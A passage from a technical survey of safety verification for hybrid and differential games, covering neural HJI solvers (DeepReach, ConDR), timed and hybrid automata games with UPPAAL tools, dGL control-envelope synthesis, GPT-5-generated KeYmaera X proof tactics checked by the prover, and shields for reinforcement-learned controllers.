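DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates V at a given state and time. The training program picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the HJI equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. The program begins with short horizons and gradually lengthens them.

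As *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, the computing resources needed depend mainly on how complicated V is and much less on the number of dimensions. Complicated systems are still difficult, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as data-inefficient at locating their boundaries. Other work extends DeepReach to more games. For example, the method in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) handles games with no formula for the best y and the worst z by solving that small game numerically during training.

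A network that satisfied the equation everywhere would give the exact winning region, but no trained network does. DeepReach's training also penalizes errors in both directions equally, so the network may overestimate V and label losing states as safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that its target is a function slightly below V. They proved that this function never exceeds V and is at most ετ below it, where ε is a margin the designer chooses. In the two-aircraft game they used ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, so the function is at most 0.02 too low, compared with a collision radius of 0.25.

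This theorem is about the ideal function, which the trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues therefore also tested how often a vehicle collides when the network's control law takes over at the boundary:

| System | No override | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 dimensions | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, 6 dimensions | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cooperating vehicles, 9 dimensions | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
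| Quadrotor and obstacle, 13 dimensions | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

In the first two rows, the evader starts from states from which an exact solution shows it can win, and the pursuer uses a learned strategy, so every collision is an error of the method. The other two systems have no adversary, and failure may have been unavoidable from some of their starting states.

The most worrying result is in the second row, where ConDR mislabelled only 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states in six dimensions, yet the evader still lost from 7.8 per cent of winning positions. One likely reason is that the control law depends on the slope of V, which can be wrong even where the sign of V is right.

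No exact solution is available for comparison for the two largest systems, so Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 random states and times and calculated a limit on the network's error in the equation. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the error stays below this limit in 99 per cent of cases drawn in the same way. This guarantee is useful against random disturbances but much weaker in a game, because the opponent may steer toward the remaining 1 per cent.

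### Comparison with a dGL proof

| | HJI on a grid | Neural HJI | dGL proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the invariant | The solver | The training program | A person or a search program |
| Speeds, sizes and other parameters | Fixed numbers | Usually fixed numbers | Symbols, with conditions on them |
| Time covered | A chosen horizon, or unlimited if V settles | A chosen horizon | Unlimited |
| Error within the model | Small, in either direction | A statistical limit at best | None |
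| Dimension | Up to about 5 | 13 in the ConDR tests | No fixed limit |
| Control law | Yes, from the slope of V | Yes, but it may lose from winning states | Only if the proof contains a strategy or an envelope |

The grid method suits the two-aircraft game well. The winning region has a curved boundary in three dimensions, and nobody has to describe its shape in advance. The solver approximates the largest possible winning region, while a dGL proof often establishes a smaller one that is simpler to describe. The airship's condition C, for example, leaves out some safe positions that a grid computation would include. Butte contrasts the accurate winning regions of dGL with numerical approximations, but for games with loops, that accuracy depends on finding an exact invariant.

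The airship proof covers every propeller strength, turbulence, wind and obstacle radius that meets the stated conditions. A grid computation covers one combination of these values, unless the designer adds axes for the parameters. The wind needs two axes and the other three parameters need one each, so with the airship's two position coordinates the grid would have seven axes and, at 100 points per axis, 10¹⁴ points. By contrast, the proof that Isaacs's faster evader escapes is the same short calculation in two, three or twenty dimensions. For more complicated invariants, the number of variables does matter, because checking real arithmetic can become very slow as variables are added.

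A dGL proof also requires less trust in software. *Differential Hybrid Games* points out that a grid result would be as trustworthy only if the solver and its error bounds were formally verified, which would be very hard to do. Platzer found and fixed a mistake in the correctness proof of an earlier paper on differential games, and its authors confirmed the mistake.

A designer can combine the two methods by computing the region for a few sets of parameter values, looking for a formula that fits, and then proving the formula in dGL. For the car and the wall, the designer could guess the boundary v² = 2bd from plots for several braking strengths, where b is the deceleration that remains against the strongest wind. The earlier proof for a car without wind still works with b in place of 5, and it covers every b > 0.

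## Computing winning regions exactly: timed and hybrid automata

A grid computation only approximates the winning region. For some games, a program can calculate the region exactly and produce a controller without anyone supplying an invariant. This is possible when the infinitely many states fall into finitely many groups and, within each group, the same player wins from every state.

### Timed games

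A timed automaton has finitely many locations connected by transitions, and clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition may have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must be true when the system takes the transition, and it may reset some clocks to zero. A location may limit how long the system can stay there. The state consists of the current location and the clock values. In a timed game, Angel controls some transitions and Demon controls the rest.

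*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) gives the example of a conveyor belt made of LEGO. A box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each of four stations, and Demon chooses the exact time. Angel can kick the box off the belt once, and she wins if she does so at the fourth station. Her strategy is to wait until the box gets there and kick it within 8 seconds, before Demon can move it on.

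To solve a timed game, a program works backward from the goal, as in the calculation of dGL winning regions. Cassez, Larsen and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, define a round as follows. Angel proposes a delay and one of her transitions. Demon either lets this happen or takes one of his own transitions first. A state is a controllable predecessor of a set T if Angel has a proposal that leads into T however Demon responds. Let CPre(T) be the set of these states. If Angel wants to reach a goal, the calculation starts with W₀ as the set of goal states and repeats

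```
Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ CPre(Wᵢ)
```

until nothing changes. If she wants to stay safe, it starts with all the safe states and uses ∩ instead of ∪.

Cassez and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has one clock, x. With names added for the locations, its transitions are:

| From | To | Player | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gate | Angel | x ≤ 1 |
| Start | Detour | Demon | x < 1, and x becomes 0 |
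| Start | Trap | Demon | x > 1 |
| Gate | Goal | Angel | x ≥ 2 |
| Gate | Detour | Demon | x < 1 |
| Detour | Return | Angel | None |
| Return | Gate | Angel | x ≤ 1 |

Angel wants to get from Start to Goal. The calculation finds the winning states in four rounds:

| Round | New winning states | Angel's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate with x ≥ 1 | Wait until x = 2, then go to Goal; Demon can no longer interrupt |
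| 2 | Start with x = 1, Return with x ≤ 1 | Go to Gate when x = 1 |
| 3 | Detour with x ≤ 1 | Go to Return |
| 4 | Start with x < 1, Gate with x < 1 | Wait; if Demon interrupts, he sends her to Detour, where she wins |

A fifth round adds nothing, so W₄ is the winning region. Angel wins from Start if x is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, Demon sends her to Trap.

The table also gives Angel's strategy, which requires her to enter Gate at exactly x = 1. If she is even a thousandth of a second early, Demon sends her to Detour, and if she is late, she can no longer enter. No real clock is that accurate, so a designer should let Demon choose a small timing error and solve the game again, and in this example Angel would then lose.

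### Why the calculation ends

The conditions in this game compare x only with 1 and 2, so we can divide the values of x into six groups: exactly 0, between 0 and 1, exactly 1, between 1 and 2, exactly 2, and above 2. Two states in the same location and group allow the same moves now and pass through the same groups as time goes on. The six locations and six groups give 36 combinations, called regions. Each round of the calculation except the last adds at least one whole region, so the calculation must end. By contrast, some dGL games need infinitely many rounds.

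With several clocks, the groups must also record which clock will reach a whole number next. Since all the clocks run at the same speed, this depends on the order of their fractional parts. If x = 0.3 and y = 1.8, for instance, y reaches 2 before x reaches 1. A grouping in which equivalent states always have equivalent moves is called a bisimulation.

*On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, 1995) presented algorithms that synthesize real-time controllers by solving timed games. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks. Deciding whether Angel can reach a goal is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some games. In practice, solvers combine many regions into "zones", described by conditions such as x ≤ 5 and y − x ≥ 3.

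For safety goals, the calculation gives more than one strategy. *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems* (2012) explains that a timed game Angel can win has a most permissive controller, which lists every safe action in each state and is the largest possible control envelope.

*One-clock synthesis problems* (2026) proves that, in a class of reachability games, a winning strategy always yields a finite controller. One player chooses the timing, and the opponent picks from a finite list of symbols. Under a winning strategy, every play reaches the goal after finitely many moves, and each move has finitely many replies, so a finite tree contains all the plays up to the goal. This argument fails when Demon can choose any real number, as he can in dGL.

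### Dynamics beyond clocks

A hybrid automaton replaces clocks with variables that can follow a different differential equation in each location. An automaton for a car approaching a wall could have one location for coasting and one for braking. A hybrid game on this automaton again assigns each transition to a player. No algorithm can solve all hybrid games, so researchers have looked for restrictions that still let the states be grouped into finitely many sets.

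In a rectangular game, each variable changes at a rate that Demon chooses between constant bounds. For example, a tank might fill at 1 to 2 litres per second. *Rectangular hybrid games* (Henzinger, Horowitz and Majumdar, 1999) showed how to compute each player's winning states, even for goals such as "every request eventually gets a reply".

This result also requires any transition that changes a variable's bounds to reset the variable to a value that does not depend on its old one. Games that meet this requirement are called initialized. The simplest case is a variable with a single fixed rate in each location. If a tank starts empty and fills at exactly 3 litres per second, a guard at 6 litres is the same as a guard at 2 seconds. *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024) uses this idea to turn initialized games with fixed rates into timed games.

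Without the resets, the problem is undecidable, even for rectangular automata with no opponent (Henzinger and Raskin, 2000). If a variable can keep its value when its rate changes, the automaton can double or halve a stored number. A counter with value n can be stored as 1/2ⁿ, so the automaton can simulate a two-counter machine, which can run any program. An algorithm that decided whether the automaton reaches a given location could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

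Physical quantities rarely reset. Henzinger and Majumdar note in *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* that a designer can approximate a complicated motion with rectangular bounds as closely as desired. For example, while a car's speed is between 10 and 20 metres per second, its distance to the wall shrinks at a rate between those values. But when the speed falls below 10, the bounds change and the distance does not reset, so the model is not initialized.

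An o-minimal game allows much richer motion. Its conditions and motions must be definable in a mathematical language where every definable set of real numbers is a finite union of intervals and points. Polynomials and the exponential function meet this requirement, but the sine function over all time does not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. But every transition must also reset all the variables to values that don't depend on the old ones. When a car started to brake, for example, the game would have to discard its current distance and speed. *O-Minimal Hybrid Reachability Games* is the main work on solving these games for reachability goals.

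*Specifications for decidable hybrid games* (Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2012) removes this restriction with STORMED games. Variables can keep their values, but every motion and every jump must make progress in one common direction. The guards must also lie a minimum distance apart and within a bounded range. Together, these conditions limit the number of transitions in a play.

In the example, one aircraft flies straight toward a runway while another joins its path. The controller can make the second aircraft speed up, slow down or keep its speed before it flies a quarter circle onto the final approach. Only the distance along the path matters for safety, so the model replaces the turn with a straight segment of the same length, which removes the sines and cosines. Both aircraft always move forward, and the manoeuvre ends at the runway. A follower car that drives for an unlimited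 time does not fit this class, because Demon can play any number of rounds.

| Class of game | Motion | Values at a transition | Can an algorithm find the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed | All clocks run at the same speed | Stay the same or become zero | Yes |
| Initialized rectangular | Rates between constant bounds | Must reset if the bounds change | Depends on Angel's control over timing |
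| Rectangular without these resets | Rates between constant bounds | May stay the same | Not in general |
| O-minimal | Any motion definable in the chosen language | Must forget their old values | Yes, if formulas in the language are decidable |
| STORMED | As for o-minimal games, but always progressing in one direction | May stay the same | Yes, if formulas in the language are decidable |

For polynomials, Tarski's algorithm decides the formulas in the last two rows.

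Decidability depends on the rules of interaction as well as the physics. According to Vladimerou and colleagues, initialized rectangular games are decidable if Angel can only allow or forbid transitions, but undecidable if she also chooses when they happen. If she observes the state only at discrete instants, even rectangular games without resets are decidable. Digital controllers observe the state this way, so the undecidable cases may matter less for engineering than the table suggests.

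Delays can also make an easy game undecidable. In Larsen and Zimmermann's second version of the conveyor belt, Angel can order a kick that happens either 13 or 22 seconds later. The box reaches the fourth station 16 to 20 seconds after it arrives at the second, and leaves the fourth 24 to 30 seconds after that same arrival. Angel can therefore win by ordering a 22-second kick as soon as the box arrives at the second station. If the time at each station varies from 6 to 10 seconds instead, she has no winning strategy.

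Larsen and Zimmermann prove that timed games with such delays are undecidable if any number of actions can be pending, even when Demon has no actions. With a fixed limit on pending actions, they convert the game into an ordinary timed game that existing tools can solve, though the worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

### Players who stop time

The basic rules of timed games, unlike those of dGL, allow Zeno strategies. A player could make infinitely many moves in less than a second and so prevent an event due after one second from ever happening. Real controllers cannot do this, so timed games need an extra rule that stops players from winning this way.

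*A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules on a small example. Angel may move to her goal whenever a clock x is above zero, but Demon may reset x at any time. If each player can only act immediately or wait, Demon wins by repeatedly resetting x without letting any time pass.

Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a better rule in 2003. Both players secretly propose a delay and an action, and the shorter delay wins the round. If infinitely many rounds take only a finite time, Angel wins only if she was responsible for finitely many of them. She can now win the example by proposing delays of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 second and so on. To keep proposing shorter delays than hers, Demon would have to reset x infinitely many times in less than a second, which would make him responsible for those rounds. If she always proposed half a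 second, he could reset x every quarter of a second forever and win legitimately.

However, this rule can punish a player for waiting. Suppose Angel has no available action until Demon makes a choice, which he must do within a second. She still has to propose delays, and they must add up to less than a second. If Demon lets all of them happen, time never reaches his deadline and Angel is blamed. Geeraerts and colleagues therefore let a player with no available action pass, so Demon loses if he doesn't choose.

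They also built the first solver for timed games with parity goals, such as visiting a charging station again and again. Its running time grew linearly with the number of transitions in one family of single-clock test games, but in general it grew exponentially with the number of clocks.

dGL needs no rule about blame because every play ends, but this can change the winner. In a direct dGL version of the clock example, Angel controls the repetition, so Demon wins by resetting x in every round, as in the filibuster game. The dGL rule counts endless delay against the player who controls the repetition, even if the other player causes it. A modeller who considers Demon's resets unrealistic can require at least a tenth of a second between them. Angel then wins by moving 0.05 seconds after a reset.

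### UPPAAL TIGA and UPPAAL Stratego

UPPAAL TIGA, developed at Aalborg University, solves timed games. The user draws the automata and states a safety or reachability goal, and the tool either returns a winning strategy or reports that none exists. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues describe its "on-the-fly" algorithm in *UPPAAL-Tiga*. The algorithm explores forward from the initial state while working backward from the goal, so it can ignore states that no play reaches and stop as soon as the answer is determined.

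Cassez and colleagues' introduction includes an example of a juggler with two plates spinning on sticks. Each plate is stable for 5 seconds at the start. The juggler can spin one plate at a time, for at least a second. Spinning a plate for up to 2 seconds keeps it stable for another 3 seconds, and a longer spin keeps it stable for 5. Demon controls a mosquito that takes a second off a plate's remaining time whenever it touches the plate. If the mosquito must wait at least 2 seconds between touches, TIGA finds a strategy that keeps both plates up forever. If it has to wait only 1 second, the juggler has no winning strategy, which simulations could suggest but not prove.

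Cassez, Jessen and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*, used TIGA to synthesize a controller for an industrial oil pump from HYDAC. The pump supplies 2.2 litres per second, but the machine it feeds can use 2.5, so the controller has to build up a reserve. It must keep the oil level within safe limits and should also keep it low to reduce the pressure in the system.

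Because an oil level is not a clock, the team divided both the level and time into discrete steps to make the game solvable. TIGA's exact answer applied only to this simplified game, so they also had to verify the controller with PHAVer, a tool for hybrid systems, and simulate it in Simulink. Later work that avoided numerical errors improved the pump's results by up to 7.5 per cent. In *Guided Controller Synthesis for Climate Controller Using Uppaal Tiga*, Jessen, Rasmussen and colleagues similarly combined TIGA and Simulink to generate code for climate control in a pig stable.

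UPPAAL Stratego, a related tool, looks for controllers that are efficient as well as safe. It first computes the safe actions in each state, as TIGA does. It then simulates many runs in which the environment behaves randomly, and uses machine learning to find which of the safe actions have the lowest average cost. The safety guarantee covers everything Demon can do in the model, but the cost estimate depends on the assumed probabilities. The set of safe actions can also serve as a shield for a separately trained controller.

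### What automation costs

The main advantage of these methods over dGL is that nobody has to find an invariant or write a proof. If Angel can win, the program produces her strategy. If she can't, the designer learns that the model or the goal has to change, which a failed attempt at a dGL proof doesn't show.

These exact methods apply to far fewer models than dGL does. For example, when the car braking in front of a wall changes mode, its distance and speed carry over unchanged, so the model satisfies neither the o-minimal nor the initialized rectangular restriction. In dGL, the invariant v² ≤ 10d was enough to prove the car safe.

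Timed games, like grid computations, need specific numbers. *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games* (2025) instead replaces the numbers in guards with symbols and computes strategies that depend on them. Its method is a semi-algorithm, so it may run forever on some games.

Finally, every round of these games follows the same pattern, in which time passes and then one of the players takes a transition. Platzer contrasts this with dGL, which allows moves in any order and loops inside loops. A modeller can often represent a different order by adding locations. For instance, if Demon chooses a road before Angel chooses a speed, the game needs a separate location for each road. But when Demon's choice is a real number, such as the speed of the car ahead, finitely many locations can't represent every possible value.

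## Automatic proof and controller synthesis: results on benchmark games

No program can find the winner of every dGL game, but a program can guess an invariant or a strategy and then check it. Recent programs of this kind solve some games that used to need an expert.

For the follower car, we might ask the program for only a proof that Angel wins from every gap g ≥ 0, for one winning strategy, such as u = 0, or for the whole control envelope u·T ≤ g. A constructive proof would always contain a winning strategy. The envelope leaves the designer, or a learned controller, the most freedom, but it is the hardest to find because the program has to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

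### Filling in the blanks

*CESAR* finds envelopes for hybrid systems in which a controller chooses from a short list of actions at least every T seconds. The user writes the model but leaves blank the conditions under which the controller may use each action. The program must fill in these conditions so that the system stays safe and some action is always allowed.

One example is a train at position p with speed v that must stop before point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B. The program allows braking at any time, and acceleration when

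```
e − p  >  vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B
```

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop. If the train travels at 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 2, it could stop within 200 metres, but it may accelerate only if more than 261.5 metres remain.

Although the model has no opponent, CESAR finds these conditions by solving a game in which Demon plays the controller and Angel decides how long each action lasts. The game's loop makes it hard to solve, so CESAR first restricts the controller to choosing one action and keeping it forever. For the train, this restriction doesn't change the conditions, because braking forever is the safest strategy.

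CESAR can also let the controller switch actions a fixed number of times. A robot in a corridor with a bend needs one switch, and CESAR finds that this is safe only if the robot travels less than the corridor's width between decisions. A vehicle circling a track indefinitely must keep switching, so CESAR cannot find its envelope.

### A map of winning states

Aditi Kabra, Jonathan Laurent, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer, who developed CESAR, extended envelope synthesis to dGL games in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*. Their program builds a subvalue map, which gives every part of a game a formula for states from which Angel can win if that part comes next. Angel may take an action if it leads to a state that satisfies the formula for the next part.

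Their first example is

```
⟨( ((v := v + a)* ∪ (v := v − 1; a := *)); {x′ = v}ᵈ )×⟩ x > 0
```

In each round, Angel can either add *a* to the speed *v* as often as she likes, or lower *v* by 1 and choose a new value for *a*. Demon then lets *x* change at speed *v* for as long as he likes, and decides whether to play another round. Angel wins if *x* is positive at the end.

The program produces this map:

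| Next part of the game | Angel can win if x > 0 and |
|---|---|
| A new round, or the choice between the two options | v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| The repeated addition `(v := v + a)*` | v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| A single addition `v := v + a` | v + a ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| The reduction `v := v − 1` | v ≥ 1 |
| The choice of a new a | v ≥ 0 |
| The motion | v ≥ 0 |

Suppose x = 1, v = −3 and a = 2. Because v is below 1, the map rules out the reduction and Angel has to take the first option. She cannot stop adding yet, because the motion would begin with a negative speed. After two additions, v is 1 and she can either stop or continue.

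If v = 0.5 and a = −1, she must again take the first option, but now she has to stop without adding anything. If v = 2, she may take the second option and choose any a, even −5. The speed is then 1, and in the next round she can leave it unchanged.

The program computes the map by working backward from the goal, as in the proof for the follower car. This gives exact formulas where there are no loops and the motion has a polynomial solution. Loops are harder because the formula for a loop depends on the formulas inside it, which depend on what Angel must achieve for the next round.

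The program therefore guesses the loop's formula by solving a simpler game. In the example, it replaces the repeated addition with a single step, in which Angel picks a number n ≥ 0 and adds a·n to v. It also replaces the outer loop with one round, since one long motion can have the same effect as several short ones. It then computes the formulas inside the loop and checks that the guess works for the original game. A bad guess fails this check, so it wastes time but cannot produce an unsafe envelope.

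### Never running out of actions

Every formula in a subvalue map describes only winning states, but this does not guarantee a useful controller. Suppose we replace the formula for the repeated addition with "false", so that Angel may never choose that option. The map still contains no losing states, but at x = 1, v = 0 and a = 0, Angel now has no permitted action, although she could have won by leaving the speed alone.

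Kabra and her co-authors call a map "inductive" if it passes further checks that prevent this. Where the map marks one of Angel's own choices as winnable, at least one option must be open to her. At Demon's choices, she must be able to win whichever option he takes. If Demon controls a loop, its formula must imply the goal, in case he stops, and Angel must be able to make the formula true again if he plays another round.

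Angel's own loops need a different check, which requires that she can still win using only the actions in the map. Suppose she may add 1 to x or subtract 1 as often as she likes, and wants to stop with x ≥ 0. From x = −1, she can win by adding 1. If the map allows only subtraction, she always has a permitted action but can never reach her goal.

A player who follows an inductive map could still postpone winning forever. In the example above, Angel may keep adding a to v if a is positive, although the rules of dGL require her to stop eventually. The abstract of *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, as published in October 2026, therefore states that a player who follows the envelope never loses, and that any definite, finite way of following it is a correct controller.

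### The most permissive map

Every game and goal has a most permissive inductive map, which gives each part of the game the exact winning region for what remains to be played. Kabra and her co-authors prove that no other inductive map allows Angel an action in play that this one forbids. They compare maps only in states that can arise during play. Otherwise, a map that forbids Angel to start could look permissive because its formulas allow many actions in later parts that she never reaches.

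The theorem does not provide a usable controller. We can write the most permissive map directly in dGL, because ⟨α⟩φ already describes a winning region. But a controller that used this formula would have to solve a game before each action, and no algorithm can do that for all games. The synthesis program therefore uses only formulas built from polynomial inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check quickly but which may leave out some winning states.

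To check whether Angel's formula misses any winning states, the program can also compute a map for Demon with the opposite goal. In the example, Demon wins a new round if x ≤ 0, or if v < 0 and a ≤ 0, because Angel then cannot make the speed nonnegative before the motion starts. Demon's winning states and Angel's together cover all states, so her formula is exact. The same is true of the other parts of this game.

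### Results on three sets of problems

The first set contains five new problems, which the program solved on a laptop:

| Problem | What the controller has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a square | Reach one corner region, moving only up or left | 21 s |
| Train | Choose when to stop accelerating and brake | 23 s |
| Highway | Stay behind a leader that may brake suddenly | 91 s |
| Surgical robot | Keep a tool within a boundary while a surgeon pushes it | 168 s |
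| Closed track | Keep moving without leaving the track | 233 s |

CESAR cannot solve any of these. Neither can NYCS, a tool for games on hybrid automata, because it needs specific numbers where these problems have symbols. The new program covers more kinds of problem, but on the eight problems used to test CESAR it took about the same time as CESAR, between 12 and 311 seconds.

The third set contains 25 randomly generated problems with specific numbers, so NYCS can also be run on them. In each, a quadcopter flies forward and has to get past any obstacles by climbing or descending, keeping to each choice for at least a second. The new program solved 17 problems, two of which had no obstacles. It timed out after 20 minutes on the other eight, two of which had only two obstacles. NYCS solved all 25, so the more general program is considerably weaker on problems that suit a specialised one.

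The program's guesses come from a library of rules for rewriting games, and users can add rules for new kinds of problem. The five new problems are therefore a poor test of how it would do on a game its developers had not considered. In a better test, from a later study by the same group, the program solved none of the five problems without new rules.

None of these tests checks whether the models fit real systems. The highway model, for example, lets a braking car go into reverse. The program therefore finds, correctly for this model, that the follower can stay safe only if it is no faster than the leader, however large the gap. Suppose the follower drives at 20 metres per second, 1 kilometre behind a leader at 10, and both can brake at just under 5 metres per second squared. If the leader never stops braking, the cars collide after about 100 seconds, when both are travelling backward at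 almost 500 metres per second. If the cars could not reverse, a gap of just over 30 metres would be enough.

### Language models that write proofs

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent, Mitsch, Platzer and Ruben Martins then used OpenAI's large language model GPT-5 to write "tactics", scripts that specify which proof rules KeYmaera X should apply. Few such scripts exist online, so GPT-5's training data must have contained little of the tactic language.

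GPT-5 first analyses which player controls each move. It then proposes a tactic, and KeYmaera X runs it and reports where the proof fails. GPT-5 summarizes the findings so far and proposes another tactic, repeating this until a proof succeeds or it reaches the spending limit.

The team tested this on five problems:

- keeping predators and prey above minimum numbers
- stopping a train that has air resistance and slow-acting air brakes
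- limiting the temperature of a chemical reaction
- absorbing enough heat in a nuclear plant with a limited amount of coolant
- choosing starting values for two linked oscillators so that the sum of their positions stays below a limit

KeYmaera X's built-in automation proved none of the five problems. GPT-5 proved two when given the full list of earlier attempts and their results, and all five when given summaries instead.

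The team ran two batches of four runs on each problem. A batch ended when one of its runs found a proof or when the batch had spent 12 dollars. Nine of the ten batches succeeded, each within 47 minutes and at a cost of between 2 and 7 dollars. An expert had needed three days to prove the coolant problem by hand.

These results are strong evidence that a language model can replace much of the expert work on proofs of this size. They are weaker evidence about games, because these problems leave Angel little to decide. In the coolant problem, a fixed rule determines the controller's actions, and in the chemical reaction, Angel has no decisions to make. In the oscillator problem, she chooses only the starting values. The authors describe this choice as delicate, but she can win by starting both oscillators at rest in the middle, where they stay forever.

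The team also designed the problems themselves. A shared test set would make it easier to compare methods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between theorem provers, with a set of problems that includes hybrid games. Provers can attempt each problem without help, with hints, or with a complete script. The team's 2026 study tested one language model, GPT-5, on five problems, so it cannot show how often the method would succeed on such a set, though newer models may well do better.

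### Keeping predators and prey alive

The predator–prey problem, the forest department's game from earlier, involves a real strategic choice. With x prey and y predators, to which Angel may add p and q in each round, the game is

```
⟨( p := *; ?(p ≥ 0); x := x + p;
   q := *; ?(q ≥ 0); y := y + q;
   {x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = cxy − gy}ᵈ )×⟩ (x ≥ m ∧ y ≥ n)
```

Here m and n are the minimum numbers, and a, b, c and g are positive constants. Prey multiply at rate a and die when they meet predators. Predators multiply by eating prey and otherwise die out at rate g.

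Neither population changes when x = g/c and y = a/b. For example, if a = 0.5, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and g = 0.2, this equilibrium is 200 prey and 50 predators. Suppose the forest has 160 prey and 40 predators, and the minimums are 150 and 30. Angel adds 40 prey and 10 predators. The populations then stay at 200 and 50 however long Demon waits, so Angel never has to add more.

If Angel added only the prey, the populations would start to cycle, and the prey would fall to about 139. Demon could stop the game at that point and win.

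The 49-line tactic that GPT-5 found applies the loop rule with an invariant that keeps each population between its minimum and its equilibrium value. It then chooses p = g/c − x and q = a/b − y, which the invariant guarantees are nonnegative.

The last step is to prove that the populations stay at equilibrium. The most common rule for invariants does not apply directly, because the prey's rate of change, ax − bxy, is not zero in every state. GPT-5 instead used a less common rule for equations, which let it check the rates only where x = g/c and y = a/b. Both rates are zero there, which proves that the populations stay at equilibrium for unlimited time. By comparison, in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition, tools that compute the motion numerically were asked to cover only 3.64 units of time on a problem with the same kind of equations.

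The proof shows that Angel wins in the model, but its strategy would be hard to use in a forest because it needs exact animal counts, and p and q may not be whole numbers. If the department ends up with 199 prey instead of 200, the populations begin a small cycle. The strategy no longer works if one of them is above its equilibrium value at the next opportunity, which may happen.

### Why a wrong suggestion cannot prove a false theorem

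KeYmaera X, not GPT-5, determines whether a proof is correct. It accepts a theorem only if it can derive it with the rules of dGL, and a tactic only specifies which rules to try. If GPT-5 had proposed an invariant for the forest without upper limits on the populations, the proof would have remained unfinished. The tactic would have failed at the step that requires g/c − x not to be negative, because this is false whenever there are too many prey.

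We still have to trust KeYmaera X and the solver Z3, which checks the arithmetic. The predator–prey proof exposed a bug in KeYmaera X, but the bug only blocked a valid step. The tactic works around it by adding the fact 1 = 1.

We also have to trust the formula itself, because a modelling error can make a correct proof useless.

### From proofs to controllers

The team also used GPT-5 to construct subvalue maps. A program works backward through the game and computes the easy formulas. GPT-5 guesses the others, and Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 decides whether to attempt a more detailed proof or change an earlier guess.

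This produced correct maps for four of the five problems, within a limit of four runs and 10 dollars per problem. Each success cost 0.70 to 5.50 dollars and took 6 to 41 minutes. The coolant problem was still unsolved when its budget ran out. When the team removed the detailed proofs and GPT-5's control over backtracking, only two problems were solved.

The team gave GPT-5 considerable help with the strategies by describing in words which solution they wanted. For the forest, they told it to bring the populations to equilibrium as soon as possible. GPT-5 still had to turn this into formulas and find the starting conditions under which the strategy works.

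The resulting map covers only the strategy that the team asked for, so it leaves out some ways to win. With 210 prey and 50 predators, for example, there are too many prey to use the strategy, but Angel could win by doing nothing because the populations would cycle without falling below about 190 prey and 48 predators. An envelope that included this option would need a formula for the cycles.

GPT-5 chooses the starting conditions, so it writes part of the theorem that KeYmaera X checks. The checks would accept the condition "false", under which the controller is never allowed to start. They also do not test whether a map matches the user's description. In one test, the team left out the initial analysis and planning and still got verified maps for three of the five problems. One of those maps was correct but contained a different solution from the one requested.

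## Learned controllers among uncooperative actors: experiments with shields

A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can choose among the actions in an envelope such as u·T ≤ g, as long as something keeps it there. A shield is a small program that checks each action the network proposes, passes it on if the system will stay in the winning region, and otherwise substitutes an action from the envelope.

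### A shield for the follower car

With up to T = 0.5 seconds between decisions, the follower car's envelope allows at most 6 m/s at a gap of 3 metres. Suppose the network proposes 9 m/s and the leader then stops. Without a shield, the car travels 4.5 metres and ends 1.5 metres past the point of collision. The shield replaces 9 with 6, so the car travels 3 metres and stops with a gap of exactly 0. The shield then keeps the car stopped until the leader moves.

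If the leader drives at 10 m/s instead, the shielded car ends the half second 5 metres behind the leader, while the unshielded one would have been 3.5 metres behind. The shield could also have replaced 9 with 0, which is just as safe but slower.

This guarantee depends on three conditions. First, the model has to be correct. If the leader can also reverse at 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 4 metres and the cars collide. Second, the sensor reading has to be current. If it is 0.1 seconds old and the follower has been approaching a stationary leader at 6 m/s, the true gap is only 2.4 metres, and another half second at that speed takes the follower 0.6 metres too far. Third, the system has to be in the winning region when the shield takes over. Any gap is enough for the follower because it can stop instantly. But the earlier car approaching a wall at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to brake, so a shield switched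 on at 35 metres can't prevent a crash.

### Training with the shield on

A designer can add the shield to a finished network or also use it during training. Suppose the follower's network trains without a shield behind a simulated leader that rarely stops, and learns to tailgate. On the road, the shield constantly overrides it and creates situations that never came up in training. With the shield on from the start, the network can learn to keep a gap of at least 7.5 metres so that it can drive at full speed.

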